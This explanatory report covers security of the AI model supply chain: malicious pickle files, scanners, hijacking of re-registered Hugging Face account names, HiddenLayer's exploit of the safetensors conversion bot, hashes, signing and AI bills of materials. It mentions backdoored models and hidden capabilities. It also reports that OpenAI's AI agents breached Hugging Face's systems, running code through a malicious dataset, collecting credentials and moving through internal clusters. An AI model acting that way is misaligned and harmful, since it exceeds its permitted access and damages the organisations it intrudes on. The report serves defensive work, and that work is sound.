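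Testing finds only the misbehaviour that the test inputs trigger. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models*, researchers showed in October 2026 that a model can contain hidden capabilities that are provably hard to find under standard cryptographic assumptions, even with full access to its weights. Watching a model's network connections can also miss malicious code. The password stealer in the privacy-filter case looked for signs that it was running on a test machine, so a test that shows no suspicious activity does not prove that a program is harmless.

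### Commercial scanners and cheaper protections

When Harkins dismissed companies' existing scanners in March 2025, he was largely right about at least one ordinary antivirus program, ClamAV. Hugging Face, which runs this free program on uploads, says in its older guide that it "doesn't cover pickle exploits". In August 2025, Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced that the program could now detect risky code in common pickle-based model files.

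*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, names the free model scanners PickleScan and ModelScan and introduces a scanner for Fickling, the consultancy's own free tool. Trail of Bits thinks that people who download models from hubs have "little to no protection" against malicious files. For GGUF files, Düzgün offers a free program that detects suspicious templates and hidden data, and rebuilds a clean copy with the same weights.

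A commercial scanner may still be worth buying for a company that downloads models every day in many formats and wants one tool to block bad files and keep records. HiddenLayer's researchers clearly understand attacks that simple pickle scanners do not look for, but that does not mean the company's scanner detects them reliably, and Harkins gives no detection or false-alarm rates for his company's product. A buyer could ask for a trial on its own files, including some harmless pickle models and a tokenizer with one altered entry.

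Neither safe formats nor isolation requires anyone to recognise the attack. Safetensors blocks code in the weights file even if a scanner would miss it. Isolation means loading the model on a machine with no passwords, company data or connection to the rest of the network, so that malicious code has little to steal and no way to spread. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends both. Isolation takes engineers some time, and much of its protection ends when the company starts using the model with real data. Even so, most companies should probably adopt these two measures and the free scanners before they pay for another scanner.

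### An invented example

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort customers' letters by type of claim. An employee finds one on Hugging Face, published by an unfamiliar account and described as a well-known model with extra training on insurance letters. The repository contains weights in pickle format, a tokenizer, a chat template and a Python script, with instructions to run it.

The security team downloads everything to an isolated machine but runs nothing yet. The model has no safetensors version, so the team cannot accept it without further checks. Hugging Face shows no warnings. PickleScan flags one function in the weights file, but an engineer recognises it as part of a standard mathematics library and treats the warning as a false alarm.

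The engineer then reads the script. It only loads the model, which the insurer's own software can do, so she deletes the script. If it had fetched commands from an outside server, she would have rejected the whole repository, since a publisher who hides malware in one file cannot be trusted with the others. The tokenizer and chat template match those of the well-known model.

Next she converts the weights to safetensors. This requires loading the pickle file once, which could run code that PickleScan missed, so she does it on the isolated machine, saves only the numbers and wipes the machine afterwards. She loads the converted copy on a second isolated machine that records any attempt to connect to the internet. The model correctly sorts 94 per cent of 2,000 old letters, with the customers' names removed, and makes no attempt to connect.

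The insurer accepts the converted copy and keeps the pickle file off its network. A hidden phrase in a letter could still make the model produce the wrong output, and none of these checks would have found that flaw. The insurer therefore uses the model to suggest a category for each letter but gives it no access to payments, and a clerk confirms the category before anyone acts on the claim.

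## Establishing where a model came from and what it contains

A company can inspect a model that its own staff download, but it can rarely see the models inside the products and services it buys. Harkins told ReversingLabs that he would ask suppliers where the model came from, whether they scanned it, how they protect it while it runs, how they check its output, and what they do when something goes wrong.

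### Questions for suppliers

Harkins would send these questions to law firms, accountants and the companies that run the building, as well as to the software suppliers most companies would think of. A law firm may use AI to draft a patent filing or a brief in an employment case, and a breach of its model could expose the client. His building example is a lift manufacturer that uses AI to move people through tall buildings, about 30 per cent more efficiently by his account of a Harvard case study.

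He also wants companies to question every security vendor, "including the ones you've got today", because security products have privileged access to a customer's systems. HiddenLayer is a security vendor too, so its customers should ask it the same questions.

Harkins gives the questions but doesn't say what a good answer would be. When asked where a model came from, the supplier should name the publisher, the exact version and any base model it trained further. "A leading open model" is too vague, because the customer could not tell whether a problem with a particular version affected them. Many suppliers don't hold the model's files themselves, but send data to a model that another company runs. They should name that company and the model version, and explain how they would learn of a change.

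A supplier asked about scanning should say which files it scanned, with what tool and when, and whether it scans again after each update. One that answers only "yes" may have run an antivirus program on the weights once and never checked the tokenizer.

HiddenLayer sells monitoring software that addresses the question about protection in use, but a supplier can answer it well without such a product. A law firm might reply that its model can access only the current case, cannot send anything outside the firm, and produces drafts that a lawyer checks line by line. That check also answers the question about output. An accountant whose model sorts thousands of invoices cannot check every one, and should instead give an error rate from a test on invoices with known answers.

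The supplier should name a contact for incidents, promise to notify customers of them within a set number of hours, and explain how it would keep operating with the model switched off. The customer needs a plan as well. Harkins holds some customers partly responsible for the disruption they suffered after the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update in 2024, because they had not prepared for a piece of code to fail.

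A large company would need a long time to ask every supplier all these questions, and Harkins does not suggest an order. It could reasonably start with suppliers that hold sensitive data or could halt the business. The lift model could be checked later, since its failure would probably only mean longer waits for a lift.

### Why a name does not prove origin

A supplier may honestly say that its model came from a well-known publisher on Hugging Face and still be wrong. Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name. The attackers behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter used an account name resembling OpenAI's, but an attacker can sometimes get a publisher's exact account name.

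When a publisher deletes its account, Hugging Face lets anyone register the name again, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can then upload a malicious model under the old name, and any program still set to download the original will get the malicious one instead.

When an owner deletes a model, programs that download it stop working until somebody replaces it, which gives users some warning. Users may get no warning if the owner transfers the model instead. Suppose one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, even after the buyer deletes the old account. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the models, the same requests fetch the attacker's files, and users notice no interruption.

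Unit 42 tested this on cloud services from Google and Microsoft, which offer many Hugging Face models in their catalogues. On each service, the researchers found models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access to the machine running it. On Google's Vertex AI, they reached a container, an isolated environment with limited access. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they obtained the permissions of the machine that ran the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could register.

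Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, but researchers already knew of the weakness. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) describes how a team renamed its own test account and found that Hugging Face redirected the requests and that the old name became available. Unit 42 does not report a real attack of this kind.

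### The safetensors conversion service

Even a file in the right account may have come from someone else. HiddenLayer demonstrated this in February 2024 on a Hugging Face service that converted pickle models to safetensors. A user could enter the name of any public repository. The service loaded the pickle file, saved the weights as safetensors, and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The requests came from SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account.

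According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the conversion service used PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which runs any code in a pickle file. The researchers added code to AlexNet, an old image classifier, and tested it on a local copy of the service. The code ran, but the conversion failed because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1 per cent. They then wrote code that replaced the size check, while the service was running, with an unrelated function that never reported an error. The new version also worked on Hugging Face's live service and produced a pull request.

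An attacker could have used this method to steal the bot's login token and propose changes to any repository as the bot. They could also have altered the service so that it tampered with every model it converted afterwards. HiddenLayer says it did not leak the bot's token, and it tested the second attack on an imitation of the service.

Owners had good reason to accept the bot's proposals, which looked like security improvements from Hugging Face. Google had accepted one for an image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer detected no sign of tampering in that model.

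HiddenLayer's press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), was less careful. It mentions 905 models from Google and Microsoft, which is the total the two companies hosted, not the number the bot had changed. It also counts more than 42,657 pull requests from the bot, "any of which have the potential to be compromised". The researchers had shown that someone could abuse the service, but had no evidence that anyone had.

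The converter's code on Hugging Face now loads files in a weights-only mode, which makes PyTorch refuse arbitrary functions in a pickle file. An older version there lacks this setting, but a copy that a user stored there in June 2024 has it, so the developers probably added it within about four months of HiddenLayer's report. The setting blocks the researchers' method but does not rule out that an attacker used it earlier.

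In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face's own systems. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models, and no other source appears to have reported any alterations. A company that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could have checked its own downloads against them.

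### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters, and changing a single weight in a file of many gigabytes produces a completely different string. A company calculates the hash when it approves a model and stores the hash separately from the model. Before loading the model again, the company recalculates the hash and compares the two. If they match, the file has not changed.

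A matching hash does not prove that the first copy was genuine. The company can compare its hash with one from the publisher, but this helps only if an attacker could not have changed both the model and the published hash. A hash on the model's own Hugging Face page is therefore of little use if someone has taken over the publisher's account.

Pinning applies the same idea to downloads. A program that requests a model by name alone normally gets the latest version. Hugging Face gives each version of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents and history, and a developer can pin a download to one version by setting "revision" to its identifier. If an attacker re-registers the name and uploads different files, the old identifier will not exist in the new repository, so the download will fail.

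Unit 42 recommends pinning models to a specific version and, for sensitive systems, keeping a scanned copy on the company's own storage. Developers also need to find the model names already in their code, which can appear in default settings and example notebooks. A pinned model does not receive corrections, so someone has to decide when to move to a new version and repeat the checks.

Model signing adds evidence of who released the files. The publisher calculates a hash for every file, including the tokenizer and any scripts, and signs a list of the hashes with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should hold. It releases the list and signature with the model. The user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which anyone can have. If an attacker changes a file, its hash will not match the list, and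 the signature check will fail if the attacker changes the list too.

To rely on a signature, the user has to know whose key to expect. An attacker who takes over an abandoned account can sign a malicious model with a different key, and the signature will still be valid. A valid signature also does not show that a model is safe. A publisher may sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data, and anyone who steals the publisher's key can sign anything with it.

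Harkins told ReversingLabs in January 2025 that he expected CoSAI to produce more standards for model signing, similar to those for code signing. The two work in much the same way, but Windows and macOS check many programs' signatures automatically and warn the user about a problem, while someone who downloads a model usually has to run the check themselves.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing and verifying models. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped develop it. CoSAI published guidance on signing machine-learning files later that year. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, but it is unclear how many other publishers had adopted signing by late 2026. A company that accepted only signed models would probably have to give up many of those it uses now.

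### The AI inventory

A company also needs to know which of its systems use a given file. Harkins wants security teams to build an AI inventory and find ways to list the flaws in their models, as part of their existing work tracking equipment and software weaknesses. He suggests AI might help with the extra work.

An inventory will miss models that employees use without telling anyone. Harkins thinks many companies made this worse by banning ChatGPT when it appeared, because employees went around the ban and security teams could no longer see what they were doing. He would rather slow people down than stop them, and compares this to a roundabout, where drivers take more care but keep moving. His example is a screen that appears before employees open a chatbot and reminds them not to share personal information or intellectual property.

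Harkins guesses that simple measures like this could have removed "probably 95 percent of the risk". A company could try something similar for downloaded models by offering a library of approved copies that is easier to use than the hub.

### What an AI bill of materials records

An inventory lists a company's models and where they run, while an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what one AI system contains. Harkins does not mention AIBOMs in either of his ReversingLabs interviews, but his company, HiddenLayer, promotes them. Pearcy (2025) wrote in *Built-In AI Model Governance* that HiddenLayer's product automatically generates an AIBOM for every model it scans.

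Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make a fuller case in *Driving AI Transparency*, a June memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Friedman led US government work on the software bill of materials, the older kind of list that the AIBOM builds on, and now advises industry on the subject.

Friedman and Leiserson would start with a full list of the software in the system. For each model, they would add its name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, original creator and the models it derives from. Each dataset would have similar entries, plus a note of how sensitive the data is. They list the supplier and creator separately because a company may download a model from an account that had no part in training it.

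Suppose that the insurer from the earlier example trains its letter-sorting model further on its own letters. The main entries in its AIBOM might look like this, with every name and number invented:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model and version | letter-sorter 2.0, trained by the insurer |
| Source | lettertools/claims-model on Hugging Face, version 4be1…09 |
| Format | Safetensors, converted by the insurer from pickle |
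| Hash | SHA-256 9f2c…41ab |
| Base model | Oakleaf 1.3 from Oakleaf Labs, SHA-256 c07d…e5b2 |
| Training data | 40,000 of the insurer's letters, names removed; data used by lettertools unknown |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Scan result | October 12, 2026: one false alarm in the pickle file, nothing in the converted copy |

Friedman and Leiserson do not include scan results among their basic entries, but it is convenient to keep them in the same place.

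Two months later, Oakleaf Labs withdraws version 1.3 after discovering that someone planted a backdoor through its training data. The insurer's security team searches its AIBOMs for the hash of Oakleaf 1.3. The search finds the letter sorter, whose own name and hash do not reveal the connection, and a tool for summarising phone calls that another department built on a renamed copy. The search correctly excludes a third system, which uses Oakleaf 1.2.

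The inventory shows where the two affected models run. Clerks go back to sorting letters by hand, and the team switches off the call tool. The team also writes to the insurer's suppliers. One replies the same day, saying its product uses Oakleaf 1.3. Another kept no records and takes three weeks to find out whether its product does. The team still has to test whether the backdoor survived the later training, because the AIBOM cannot show that.

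Companies mostly exchange these lists in two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the software security foundation OWASP. SPDX began as a way to track open-source licences, and CycloneDX came out of security work, but both now have entries for models, datasets and their origins. HiddenLayer exports its AIBOMs in CycloneDX. Most companies can use whichever format their existing tools read.

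Deciding which entries to require is harder. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published 48 "minimum elements" for AI systems but made none of them mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson therefore doubt that the list can serve as a minimum.

### Objections to AIBOMs

Many of the largest AI companies keep their training data secret, so an AIBOM will often lack the information a buyer most wants. Friedman and Leiserson accept this, but want suppliers to record each gap as a "known unknown". They hope a widely used list with an entry for training data will encourage companies to disclose more. This may be optimistic, but recording the gaps at least lets buyers favor more open suppliers.

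HiddenLayer's automatic AIBOMs cannot fill all of these gaps. Pearcy says the AIBOMs cover datasets, and that another feature, Model Genealogy, reveals a model's origin by analysing its computational graph. But a model file does not usually include a full record of its training data, so a scanner has to rely largely on what the publisher discloses. Two publishers can also train models with the same graph, so the graph alone may not identify which publisher made a model.

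Cost is another objection. Friedman and Leiserson warn that without an agreed minimum set of entries, companies may spend money collecting data of little use, and suppliers may have to give different customers the same facts in different forms. They want a working group from industry, government and civil society to agree on a basic set that software can largely fill in. Harkins would fund security work from the AI project's own budget. If a project gets $25 million, he thinks some of that should go towards managing its risks.

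Suppliers also have little reason to produce AIBOMs while few customers ask for them. Friedman and Leiserson propose creating demand through government contracts. At first, these would require a supplier only to keep an inventory and answer questions from it. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its exact form. In this first stage, customers would have to rely on the supplier's word, although contract law and penalties for false claims would give them some protection. The memo's draft legislation would then give officials 540 days to settle the contents of an AIBOM, and another 180 days to start requiring one in contracts.

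Companies may also collect AIBOMs and never use them. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the lists "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security". They argue that AIBOMs allow a quick response, and want security teams to work out how to use them while the requirements are still being developed. The insurer's list was useful because someone searched it and had the authority to switch off a model.

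Even an AIBOM that people use can go out of date. Some AI agents connect to new tools and data sources as they work, so a list made at release may not describe what the system uses a month later.
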